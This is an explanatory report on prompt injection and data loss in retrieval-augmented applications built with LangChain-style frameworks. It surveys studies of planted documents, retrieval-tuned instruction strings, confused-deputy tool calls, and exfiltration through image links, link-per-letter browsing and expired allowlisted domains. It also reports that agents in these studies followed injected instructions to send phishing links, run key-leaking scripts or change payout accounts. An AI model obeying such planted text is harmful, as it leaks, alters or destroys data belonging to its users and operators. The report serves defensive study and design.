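# Prompt injection and data loss in retrieval-augmented applications built with LangChain-style frameworks

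## What do retrieval-augmented applications and frameworks such as LangChain do?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer questions using documents that were not in its training data. The application searches a collection of documents, called its knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Typical uses are chatbots that answer questions about product manuals, contracts or a company's internal documentation. Developers often build these applications with frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which are software libraries that connect a model to data stores and tools. Tools are functions, such as a database query or a web request, that the application runs when the model outputs a call to them.

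In a prompt injection attack on such an application, an attacker puts an instruction into text that the model will read, and the model follows it instead of doing what the developer intended. If the application can only write answers, the usual result is a bad answer. If it can also reach a customer database or send email, the attacker may be able to disclose, alter or destroy data.

### From a document to an answer

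LangChain's JavaScript RAG tutorial shows how to build an application that answers questions about one long blog post on AI agents. One test question is "What is Task Decomposition?"

The application does most of its work before anyone asks it a question. It loads the web page, strips it down to 43,133 characters of text, and splits the text into 64 chunks of at most 1,000 characters. Neighbouring chunks overlap by up to 200 characters so that a passage at a boundary is less likely to lose its context. LangChain explains in a companion tutorial on search that whole pages would be too coarse because the surrounding text dilutes the relevant passage. An embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, and the application saves the chunks and embeddings together in a vector store, a database that searches by similarity.

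An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the question gets the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and three chunks get these:

- Chunk A, on breaking a hard task into steps: (0.6, 0.8)
- Chunk B, on planning in general: (0, 1)
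- Chunk C, a list of references: (0.6, −0.8)

Cosine similarity is a common measure of closeness. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two lists' lengths. All four lists here have length 1, so the division changes nothing. Chunk A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, chunk B scores 0.6, and chunk C scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. A top-k search returns the k best-scoring chunks, so with k = 2 the application fetches A and B.

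The tutorial sets k, the number of chunks to return, to 2. If a developer doesn't set it, LangChain's *similarity_search* method returns four. The ordinary search has no minimum score, so it returns the full number even when nothing in the store is relevant, though LangChain offers an optional cut-off. The score does not depend on who wrote a chunk or whether it is true.

In the last step, the application inserts the two chunks into a prompt template, a fixed text with a placeholder for them. The tutorial's template contains instructions to answer from the retrieved context, admit when the answer is unknown, use at most three sentences, and treat the context only as data. The model receives the template, the chunks and the question, and generates an answer. The chunks contain at most 2,000 of the post's 43,133 characters, less than 5 percent.

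LlamaIndex's *Introduction to RAG* describes much the same sequence under slightly different names. Its term for a chunk is "Node". The index filters the data down to the most relevant context, which then goes to the model with the question and a prompt.

### What a tool consists of

A tool has a name, a description, an argument schema and a function. LangChain's *Tools* guide gives an example that searches a customer database. The tool is named `search_database` and is described as finding customer records that match a query. Its schema lists two arguments, a text string for the query and a whole number for the maximum number of results. Its function is the code that does the searching. In Python, LangChain takes the tool's name, description and schema from the function's name, explanatory comment and declared argument types.

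The model gets the tool's name, description and schema, but not its code. To use the tool, the model outputs a tool call containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. The application runs the function with those values and adds the result to the conversation as a tool message, which becomes part of the model's input on its next turn. If the function returns a web page or a database row that a stranger wrote, the stranger's text enters the model's input too.

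The harm injected text can do depends a good deal on which tool arguments the model controls. In one of LangChain's examples, a tool takes a user ID from the model and returns the information stored for that user, so injected text could make it look up someone else. In another, for a financial assistant, the application supplies the current user's ID through a separate object that the model never sees, so injected text could not switch the tool to another user. A calculator example in the same guide passes the model's argument straight to Python's `eval` function, which executes it as code.

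### Chains and agents

A chain is a fixed sequence of model calls and other steps set by the developer. The tutorial application described above is one. It searches with the user's question exactly as typed, pastes two chunks into the prompt, calls the model once and returns the answer. Nothing in the chunks can add a step, because the steps are in the developer's code.

In an agent, the model first receives the same question with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the description of a retrieval tool, but no chunks. It outputs a tool call with a search query in its own words. The application runs the search, appends the two chunks as a tool message and calls the model again. The model then either answers or outputs another tool call. LangChain's *create_agent* function repeats this loop until a response contains no tool calls. According to LangChain, the default limit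 is 9,999 steps. LlamaIndex's *Agents* guide describes the same loop, with each tool result added to the chat history before the next model call.

In a harder example, LangChain asks its tutorial agent for the standard method of task decomposition and, once it has the answer, for common extensions of that method. The agent searches for the standard method, reads the result, and then searches for extensions. The chain would search once, using the whole request as its query. The agent's flexibility requires at least one extra model call whenever it searches, and LangChain warns that the agent may skip necessary searches or run unnecessary ones.

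The loop matters for security because text read at one step can influence which tool runs next and with what arguments. A chain's fixed order of steps gives an attacker fewer options but doesn't guarantee safety. If one step sends the model's output to a database engine, injected text can reach the engine through that output.

### The frameworks in late 2026

Much of the research on attacking these frameworks used versions from 2023 and 2024, and the code has changed a lot since. LangChain dates its first release to October 24, 2022, when the library consisted mainly of ready-made chains and a common interface to different models. LangChain added general-purpose agents that December. By October 2024 the company had marked most of its chains and agents as deprecated, and version 1.0, released on October 20, 2025, replaced all of them with a single agent design. Developers can still install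 the old ones from a separate package, `langchain-classic`.

LangChain now maintains three open-source packages at different levels. LangGraph, the runtime, executes workflows that mix fixed steps with model-driven ones, saves their state so they can resume after a failure, and can pause them for a person to inspect. The LangChain package is built on LangGraph and provides standard interfaces for models, tools and the agent loop. Deep Agents adds planning, file storage and subagents that take on parts of a task.

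The current Python version of the RAG tutorial uses Deep Agents. According to LangChain, the search tool writes each retrieved chunk to a file and gives the main agent only the file's path. Subagents read one chunk each and send back summaries, which the main agent uses to write its answer. This keeps the full chunks out of the main agent's context, but a model still reads each one and passes its summary to the main agent.

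A developer creates an ordinary LangChain agent by calling `create_agent` with a model, a list of tools and a system prompt. A fourth setting, middleware, takes code that intervenes in the agent's loop, for instance to make it wait for human approval before a destructive action. There is no middleware by default, so the agent has no approval step unless the developer adds one there or writes one into the tools. The tutorial's "chain" is now technically an agent too, with an empty tool list and middleware that inserts the chunks.

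LlamaIndex also began in late 2022, with more emphasis on getting documents into a model. It is still available as a Python toolkit of data connectors, indexes, query engines, agents and workflows, but the company now focuses on LlamaParse, its document-parsing product. In a post explaining the change, the company argues that general-purpose frameworks matter less than they did, partly because coding agents can now write the connecting code themselves. In the same post, it reports that the framework is downloaded 5.2 million times a month, so plenty of software still depends on it.

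How far the older experiments apply depends on what they attacked. A flaw in one particular prompt or chain from 2023 may remain only in `langchain-classic` and in applications that nobody has upgraded. But an attack that needs only a tool result to enter the model's context still applies, because current agents still add tool results to the context.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Developers see a conversation as separate messages, each with a role (system, user, model or tool). The model receives a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), with markers where each message starts. Training can teach a model to give the system prompt more weight than a tool message, but this is a learned tendency that the program does not enforce. A developer can send a database engine a query and a user's input separately, so that the engine never treats the input as part of the command,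 but language models have no equivalent way to separate instructions from data.

In LangChain's tutorial, retrieved text can go into any of three parts of the same sequence. The chain puts it in the system prompt alongside the developer's instructions, a variant of the chain appends it to the user's message, and the agent receives it as a tool message.

This can go wrong without an attacker. The tutorial's blog post describes the JSON format (a structured data format) in which Auto-GPT, an early agent program, had to reply. LangChain warns that if a search returns that chunk, the model may answer the user in JSON. In the tutorial's sample run, one of the two chunks fetched for the question about the standard method begins with a system message quoted in the blog post, which includes an instruction to think step by step.

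LangChain recommends telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, putting clear delimiters around that text, and checking the output. Its tutorials include such wording, but LangChain warns in the JavaScript tutorial that "no mitigation is foolproof" and in the Python one that its prompts and source labels "do not provide reliable protection".

There are two ways for an attacker to get an instruction into the sequence:

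- In direct prompt injection, the attacker types it into the application to override what the developer intended. The attacker is a user, and can read the reply and try again.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in content that the application later retrieves while serving someone else. The attacker may have no account on the application at all.

Indirect prompt injection is possible wherever outsiders or other employees can write to something the application reads. LangChain lists Google Drive, Slack and Notion among the sources its loaders can use to fill a knowledge base, and many people write in all three. The application must first retrieve the planted text, which in the tutorial means the text must rank among the top two chunks for a user's question. Any tool call the text then triggers runs with whatever access the application has while serving that user. The attacker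 usually cannot see the reply, so they need some way to get data out.

### Three kinds of data loss

Data loss here means unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction of data. A support chatbot with access to a customer database could cause all three. It discloses data if it shows one customer another's address, or if it sends the address to an attacker's server, which is called exfiltration. The original record remains in place, so the operator may not notice. The chatbot alters data if it changes an account's email address or the balance on an order. This can also go unnoticed, and later answers will repeat the false record. It destroys data if it deletes the orders table. Destruction is the easiest to notice, and a recent backup may restore most of the data, but a backup cannot undo a disclosure.

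What the chatbot can do depends on its permissions. With read-only access to the database, it can still disclose records but cannot change or delete them.

A wrong answer is not data loss in this sense. If a planted document leads the chatbot to describe a refund policy that does not exist, the customer may lose money, but every record is intact and nobody has seen private data. Experiments with planted documents often count changed answers as successes, so a high attack success rate does not necessarily mean that data leaked or changed.

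## How often does a planted document get retrieved and change the answer?

A planted document can change an answer only if at least one of its chunks ranks in the top k for a user's question and the model then treats the chunk's claims as true or follows its instructions. The attack's success rate is the product of these two rates. For example, if searches return the planted text for 80% of questions and the model accepts or follows it in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time.

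A planted document can be retrieved without changing the answer. In *Poisoning the Neighborhood*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) planted documents in a collection of two million Wikipedia documents to try to make a model recommend something of the attacker's choice. Searches returned at least one planted document for over 72% of questions, but the attack as a whole succeeded for only 31%.

### A LangChain question-answering bot in 2024

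*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) reports one of the first tests of the whole path from planted document to answer. The test used a question-answering bot built in LangChain with default settings from framework documentation: chunks of up to 1,000 characters, an overlap of 200, and a k of 6. The bot ran on Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and pasted all the retrieved chunks into one prompt, like the tutorial chain described earlier.

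The knowledge base held 119 documents that each answered one test question, plus 3,000 unrelated ones. For each question, GPT-4 invented a false answer and wrote a document supporting it. The researchers planted these documents one at a time. They asked reworded versions of the questions, partly because the models had probably seen the originals in training. A program then checked whether each reply contained the true answer, the false one, both or neither.

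| Planted document | True answer | False answer | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8% | 0% | 0% | 25.2% |
| False answer only | 42.9% | 19.3% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| Question added at the start of the document | 42.9% | 23.5% | 19.3% | 14.3% |
| Question added just before the false answer | 38.7% | 38.7% | 19.3% | 3.4% |

A single planted document with no special preparation led to only the false answer for 23 of the 119 questions, and to both the correct and false answers for another 22. Putting the question itself next to the false answer doubled the number of replies that gave only the false answer to 46 (39%). An attacker needs no software to do this, only a good guess at what people will ask. More elaborate published methods, which search for wording that raises a document's rank, did no better, producing false answers for 18.5% to 37.0% of questions in the same position.

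Whether a reply with both answers counts as a success depends on the attacker's aim. A reader who sees two dates for the same event may check which is right. If the attacker only needs the false answer to appear in the reply, the success rates rise to 37.8% for the unprepared document and 58.0% for the one with the question beside the false answer.

None of these figures is a rate of data loss, because the bot had no tools and De Stefano and colleagues counted only wrong answers.

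### Chunk size and where the planted text sits

The position of the added question mattered because of chunking. If the attacker puts the question at the top of a long document, the splitter may separate it from the false answer. The search then finds the chunk with the question and may miss the one with the false answer. A question placed immediately before the false answer usually ends up in the same chunk. Averaged over all the methods De Stefano and colleagues tried, text added just before the false answer led to false replies 27.4% of the time, compared with 18.3% for text added at the start of the document, which was no better than adding nothing.

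Changing the chunk size between 400 and 1,800 characters made little difference in their tests. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tried smaller chunks, of 128 to 512 characters, and found a larger effect. They divided the similarity score of a planted document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. If the whole document scores 0.80 against a question and its best chunk scores 0.40, the ratio is 0.5. For PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that combines the target question with text supporting a false answer, the median ratio was about 0.71 with 512-character chunks and 0.32 with 128-character ones.

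They then attacked a full pipeline with chunking and a reranker, a second model that reads the question with each retrieved chunk and reorders the chunks. Three existing attacks succeeded 84% to 96% of the time when the application searched whole documents without a reranker, but 12% to 37% of the time in the full pipeline. Because the main comparison added chunking and reranking together, it doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop.

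Small chunks mostly stop attackers who haven't planned for them, but an attacker who expects chunking can get around it. Nie and colleagues wrote planted documents as a series of short passages, each covering the question and giving the false answer on its own, and tuned them against models similar to the target's. The documents succeeded 89% to 96% of the time in the full pipeline, and above 70% in every chunking arrangement tested.

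### The choice of k and competing documents

A small k can help the attacker. Suppose the planted chunk ranks first for a question and the chunk with the true answer ranks fourth. With k set to 2, as in LangChain's tutorial, the model receives only the false answer. With k set to 6, it receives both and may answer correctly. De Stefano and colleagues varied k from 1 to 12 and found that lower values tended to produce more false answers, especially when the attacker had optimised the document to rank highly. But if the planted chunk ranks only fifth, a k of 2 keeps it from reaching the model.

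The attack's success also depends on the number of planted and correct documents. For 20 of the questions, the researchers added web pages that gave the correct answer and more versions of the planted document. Two ordinary planted documents did about as well as one optimised document. With six planted documents, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time against one correct document, about 55% against two and about 45% against four. A company's application is easier to mislead about the refund period if only one page states it than if several do, though an attacker who can plant one document can often plant more.

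De Stefano and colleagues also combined the settings that had performed best individually into what they called an optimal configuration. It used a k of 12, chunks of 1,200 characters with an overlap of 600, a larger embedding model, and GPT-4 to write the answers. Against the unprepared planted document, correct answers rose from 42.9% to 68.9%. Nearly all of the improvement came from replies that had previously contained both answers or neither. The share of plainly false replies changed little, from 19.3% to 21.0%. The most successful attack on this configuration produced false answers for 42.9% of questions. It used a document that another language model had rewritten in the style of search-engine spam, with the false answer made prominent.

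### Instructions written to be retrieved

A document that gives a false answer has a fair chance of ranking well because it is about the question, an advantage that an instruction to email a file to a stranger lacks. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 11 public collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, by planting a single text containing an instruction and no other preparation. The text never appeared among the top five results for ordinary questions.

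In this attack, the planted text combines an instruction, which can ask for anything, with a short string of words included only to get the text retrieved. The attacker looks for the string that gives the combined text the highest cosine similarity to a chosen question. A program generates thousands of candidate strings, scores them using the embedding model, and draws the next batch mostly from words in the best ones. The attacker needs to know the question and have ordinary paid access to the embedding model, but doesn't need to see the knowledge base. Preparing a text for one question took at most 150,000 requests and cost 21 cents with OpenAI's small embedding model.

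With a string of three tokens, the planted text reached the top five for 28% of questions on average across the 11 collections. The average rose to 63% with five tokens and 94% with ten. The ten-token results ranged from 74% on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, to 100% on five collections.

The size of a collection did not predict how often the attack succeeded. To enter the top five, the planted text has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine document, so success depends on how closely the genuine documents match the question. In NFCorpus, a medical collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of about 0.64, and the attack never failed. In MS MARCO, the average was 0.75 for questions where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed.

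A string tuned on one embedding model may not work on another, so an attacker who doesn't know which model an application uses would have to guess. Strings tuned on the smallest Qwen3 model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the application used OpenAI's embeddings. Strings tuned on OpenAI's model carried over better, averaging 74% across the models tested.

Chang and colleagues then checked what models did with the retrieved text. In the RAG test, the planted instruction was to answer "Yes" to whatever the user had asked. They tested 11 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Vicuna families on all 11 collections, and the attack's success rate was often close to 100%. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable than the base versions, and larger models were no safer.

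The agent tests used real emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and ten questions that an employee might ask about them. The agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, and could search the emails, look up contacts, send messages and run code. The agents often reworded the user's question before searching, which made a planted email that merely repeated the question less likely to be retrieved. In one task with GPT-4o, such an email reached the top five only 56% of the time. Emails that combined the tuned string with the question reached the top five in 98% to 100% of runs. The table gives the success rates for those emails.

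| What the planted email told the agent to do | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Put a phishing link in an outgoing email | 84% | 74% |
| Copy the planted instruction into an outgoing email | 18% | 64% |
| Email a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script that sends out a login key | 2% | 22% |
| Run a similar script, in a system of several agents | 80% | 36% |

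Retrieval was almost certain in every row, so the differences come from what the models did after reading the email. GPT-4o nearly always sent the phishing links, a task that looked like routine office work. As a single agent, it nearly always refused to run the script. In the multi-agent system, one agent read the email and another ran the code. Chang and colleagues suggest that the second agent trusted the script because it came from another agent in the system. They also reworded the planted instruction for that system, so the jump from 2% to 80% may not be due to the extra agents alone. Each figure comes from ten questions, repeated five times.

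### Filtering pages before the model reads them

An application can try to keep planted text from reaching the model. Chang and colleagues tested some simple ways of doing this against their own attack. One was to discard retrieved text with high perplexity, a measure of how unexpected the words are to a language model. Their planted texts averaged 154 and ordinary documents 47, but repeating the planted text once within the same document cut its perplexity to 14, too low for the filter to catch. Another was to reword the user's question before searching. This lowered the retrieval rate of planted text by less than ten percentage points on most collections, and an attacker who tuned the planted text against several wordings recovered the loss.

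In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate filter. It checks how well each page in the search results matches the query, whether the page shows signs of search spam, such as repeated keywords or copied passages, and how much its wording resembles an instruction. A small statistical model combines these into a risk score between 0 and 1. The filter goes through the top 100 results in order, skips every page that scores above 0.974, and stops when it has kept ten pages. The researchers chose that threshold so that the filter would wrongly remove no more than 0.5% of clean pages in a calibration set.

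The test of the filter used 5,183 scientific abstracts, 300 queries and four kinds of planted page, which makes 1,200 cases for each search method. With keyword search, the filter cut the share of cases in which the planted page reached the model's top ten from 94% to 16%. The share fell from 85% to 14% with latent semantic analysis, an older technique that compares patterns of word use, and from 92% to 15% with a mixture of the two methods. The quality of the results for clean queries hardly changed, and the filter wrongly removed 0.59% to 0.65% of clean pages, slightly more than planned.

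Combining the signals helped. A spam-only filter let through about as few planted pages as the combined filter but did far more damage to clean results, while an instruction-only filter let planted pages through in 42% of cases. The combined filter did worst on pages that opened with a summary written for the query, which got through 21% to 23% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues wrote all their planted pages in advance and did not rewrite them to get past the filter. They also did not test search based on a modern embedding model, the kind of search that LangChain's tutorials use and that Chang and colleagues attacked.

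The researchers ran a follow-up to test whether the filter prevented hijacks, meaning replies that visibly carried out the planted instruction. They picked 104 cases in which the planted page reached the top five with no filter, and gave the pages to two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. The filter removed the planted page in 83 of these cases. But even without the filter, the researchers confirmed no hijacks under either of two prompts, though four cases remained unresolved for each model and prompt. The follow-up therefore cannot show whether the filter makes an application safer.

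### Why the results differ

A planted document is more likely to be retrieved when the attacker can predict the question precisely. Chang and colleagues tuned each text to a particular question, which is why their attack worked even against millions of competing documents. Chen and colleagues took PoisonedRAG documents written for one set of questions and tried them on new questions about the same topic. The original questions always returned a planted document, while the new ones did so 91% of the time in a collection of 10,000 documents and only 10% of the time in one of 100,000, where more genuine documents competed for each place in the results. *Rag 'n Roll* used reworded versions of known questions and a collection of about 3,100 documents, both of which favour the attacker.

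The content of the planted text affects both retrieval and the model's response. Chang and colleagues also tested documents that gave false answers. Without a tuned string, these reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, the dataset used in *Rag 'n Roll*. Adding a tuned two-token string raised that to 100%, but the model, Llama 2 7B, gave the false answer only 58% of the time. A false statement competes with true ones in the other chunks and with what the model learned in training. An instruction to ignore the other documents avoids that competition, which may explain the much higher rates in the "Yes" test, although that test used different models.

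Rerankers and other steps between the search and the model also change the outcome. Chang and colleagues did not test their attack against a reranker or against search that combines keywords with embeddings. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured each stage separately in a product-search system, where the attacker edited one product's description to get it recommended. A standard instruction added to the description worked 44% of the time when the researchers skipped the search and placed the product directly among the candidates for reranking. The rate fell to 15% when the search had to find the product first, because the added text made the description a poorer match for the shopper's query. One attack that repeated the query in the description did slightly better in the full system, rising from about 50% to 54%.

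The widest gap is between the "Yes" instruction, which almost always succeeded, and the SearchInject follow-up, which produced no confirmed hijacks. A model could satisfy the first test with one word, but the second required it to carry out a separate task, such as putting text into a cipher, in a reply of at most 128 tokens that was also supposed to judge a scientific claim. Zhou and colleagues counted a hijack only if the model had visibly completed the task, and rejected five apparent hijacks because the replies lacked the requested cipher. They also cut each source to 450 characters, though they kept the part with the instruction. Both models judged only 38% to 52% of claims correctly on clean pages, so some of the failed hijacks may reflect limited ability rather than resistance to the instruction.

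## How does tool access turn an injected instruction into lost data?

A customer who has no access to a company's database can hide an instruction in a support ticket for the company's assistant, which does have access. If the assistant's model follows the instruction, the database receives a valid request from a program with the right credentials. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its permissions on behalf of an attacker who lacks them.

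### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, illustrated the problem with an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and Tymshare stored its billing file. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system checked the compiler's permissions and let it overwrite the file, so Tymshare lost the billing information. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had permissions from both its user and its operator, and no way to specify whose permissions a request relied on.

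An assistant with tools has the same problem because it works for a user but logs in to the database with the operator's credentials. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which an agent accesses a resource that the agent is allowed to access but the user is not. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks for everyone's salary, and an agent with administrative access fetches the list.

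That condition fits direct attacks better than indirect ones. Suppose a manager who is allowed to see salaries asks an assistant to summarise an email, and the email contains an instruction to send the salary list to an outside address. A check on the manager's permissions would pass, even though the instruction came from the email's author, who is not allowed to see salaries. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data through web requests, describes this confusion as the agent's inability to reliably distinguish the user's request to open a page from instructions on the page.

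Tymshare could change its operating system so that the compiler had to select which permission to use. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models allow a comparable fix, calling them "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from data. A developer should therefore assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the application's tools.

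### From a support ticket to a sink

Suppose an online shop gives its support staff an assistant that answers questions about customer tickets. Anyone can open a ticket, and all support staff may read all tickets. An attacker opens one that describes a late delivery and also contains an instruction. When an employee asks about late deliveries, the search brings the attacker's chunk into the model's input. The instruction then reaches the shop's data in three steps:

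1. The model follows the instruction and outputs a tool call, with argument values that come from the ticket.
2. The framework finds the tool with that name, checks that the arguments have the right form and runs the tool's function.
3. The function passes the arguments to a sink, the component where text takes effect, such as a database engine or a mail server.

The second step is the last point where the framework can stop the call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the source code for this step in LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex. By default, all three check that the tool exists and use schemas to describe the expected form of its arguments, but none checks whether the user may use these particular values in this session. A schema can reject an account number of the wrong type, but it accepts an attacker's account number if it is well formed. Developers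 can add an approval step or their own check.

In a test, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prewritten tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed in a simulated payment system. The test shows what the framework does after a model has been fooled, but it doesn't measure how often models are fooled.

Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models, which measured how often they attempted an unauthorised call after reading an injected instruction. The average rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models that companies might use for high-volume work, and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. Individual models ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o-mini. The injected text presented the harmful action as necessary to the user's task. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action 2.7% of the time when the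 instruction was crude and 45.9% when it seemed to belong to the task.

### What each capability adds

The worst outcome for the shop depends on what its assistant can do. The table adds one capability at a time.

| Capability added | Worst new outcome of a planted ticket | Data loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve tickets and answer questions | An employee gets a false answer | None |
| Look up any customer's record | An employee sees records they have no right to see | Disclosure within the company |
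| Display images or fetch web pages | The attacker receives the records | Exfiltration |
| Change or delete records | The shop's records become false or disappear | Alteration or destruction |

Retrieval alone leaks nothing here only because the staff are already allowed to read every ticket. If the shop offered the same assistant to customers without restricting which tickets it can search, the assistant could show one customer another's ticket.

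The lookup tool lets injected text pull customer records into the reply. In an indirect attack, the attacker gains little from this because the reply goes to the employee. In a direct attack, the attacker is the person reading the reply, so the reply delivers the records to them. A public chatbot that can look up any customer's address can therefore leak addresses even if it can't send an email or open a web page.

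Neither kind of attack needs an outbound channel to delete data. Tymshare lost its billing file without the file being sent anywhere. An attacker who wants to destroy the shop's tickets doesn't have to receive any data, or even learn whether the attack worked.

A tool that writes to the database can also leak data. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a demonstration by General Analysis that closely resembles the shop example. The demonstration connects Cursor, a coding agent, to a Supabase database through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving models access to tools. A developer asks the agent to list recent support tickets. One ticket contains an instruction to read a private table of access tokens and post its contents as a new message in the same ticket. The attacker, who opened the ticket, can then read the tokens there. The agent's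 database role was exempt from the rules that normally limit which rows a user can see.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. Supabase's read-only mode would stop the agent from posting the message, but the company warns that injected text could still make a read-only agent include private data in its output.

### How links and images carry data out

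An application can have an outbound channel that its developer never thought of as a tool. Images are one example, and Microsoft (2025) lists them among the techniques that researchers have demonstrated for extracting data. A web address can contain data, and the server it points to can record every address that browsers request. Suppose injected text makes the shop's assistant end its reply with an image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes a customer's phone number. The employee's browser requests the image as soon as it displays the reply, which sends the phone number to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

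A link can send out the same data, but only if the employee clicks it. Either method can work in a chain with no tools, if private data is in the model's context and the chat page displays images or links. If the application has tools, injected text may be able to make the model send data through them directly, for instance by writing it to a public code repository. Microsoft also describes covert channels. If an outsider can see whether the application has called a certain tool, the presence or absence of a call reveals one bit of information.

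Developers can restrict which addresses an application may contact, but Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, collects several cases in which researchers bypassed such restrictions. Salesforce let its agent's chat page load images only from approved domains. One of those domains had expired, so researchers registered it and received data about sales leads on their own server.

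Anthropic designed the web tool in its Claude chat application so that the model could not open addresses it had made up. The tool opened only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited the last of these by building a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and more such links on every page behind them. Instructions on the site led Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

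### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, reduces these cases to a test developers can apply to a design. An attacker can steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The shop's assistant has all three once it can look up customer records and display images. Removing any one prevents the theft, and Willison considers external communication usually the easiest to remove.

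A public chatbot may meet the test without appearing to. If strangers can talk to it, their messages are untrusted content and its replies are external communication, so the only condition left to remove is its access to private data.

The trifecta covers theft and leaves out destruction. An assistant that reads tickets and can delete them, but has no way to send anything out, lacks one of its parts and can still lose every ticket. Willison (2025), in the series *Prompt injection*, acknowledged this gap and welcomed an alternative, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta's rule is that an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

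- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers altering and deleting data. But Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as safe, and Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can do harm even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any system that matters to the user, whether or not its contents are private. On that reading, the shop's ticket database is a sensitive system, and an assistant that can delete tickets has all three properties.

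The trifecta also doesn't cover disclosure inside a company, because the employee who obtains the salary list doesn't need an external channel. It identifies designs in which theft is possible but doesn't estimate how likely theft is.

### A simple model of the risk

For an indirect attack, the chance that one query leads to a loss is the product of the two rates introduced earlier, for retrieval and obedience, and a third for the action itself:

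P(loss) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed, given retrieved) × P(works, given obeyed)

The last term is the chance that the application permits the action and the action succeeds. Stealing a record may take two tool calls, one to read it and one to send it, and both must succeed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 5% of employees' questions retrieve the planted ticket, the language model follows its instruction 10% of the time, and half the resulting actions cause a loss. The chance of a loss is then 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0025, or 0.25% per query. If queries are independent, the chance of at least one loss in n queries is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)ⁿ, which is 22% for 100 queries and 92% for 1,000. Halving any one of the three probabilities lowers the 1,000-query figure only to 71%, while reducing any one to zero removes the risk from that attack.

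*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested attacks that begin in one session and take effect in a later one. When GPT-5.1 no longer had the tool for recalling its saved memories, it searched the document collection instead, found the malicious document again and acted on it. The attack succeeded in 74 of 99 runs, and the agent had used the search tool in all 74. In a version of the test without the search tool, the attack failed in all 285 runs.

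The middle probability is hard to estimate because it varies with the circumstances. Chang and colleagues' planted emails nearly always reached the model, but how often agents followed them depended on the action requested. When the agent reads the text may matter too. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-4o-mini followed an injected instruction in 12 of 20 trials when it came with the first tool result, 4 with the second, 2 with the third and none with the fourth or fifth. The paper treats only the first three positions as falling within the agent's sequence of calls, so in some trials at the fourth and fifth positions the agent may have finished before reading the instruction.

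The calculation for many queries also assumes that the queries are independent, which is often false because the same model processes the same planted ticket repeatedly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ticket's wording always works on that model and a 90% chance that it never does. The risk for a single query is still 0.25%, and the expected number of losses in 1,000 queries is still 2.5. But the shop now has a 90% chance of no losses and a 10% chance of about 25, whereas with independent queries it would have a 92% chance of at least one loss.

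Published results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, lie between those extremes. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reported that an attack on a version that operated a graphical interface, with no added safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have passed 78.6% after about eight attempts and neared 100% long before 200, so an attack that failed once evidently tended to fail again.

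Different models can also share a weakness. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on others 44% to 81% of the time. If a developer uses a second model to check the first, multiplying their failure rates may therefore greatly underestimate the risk that both fail.

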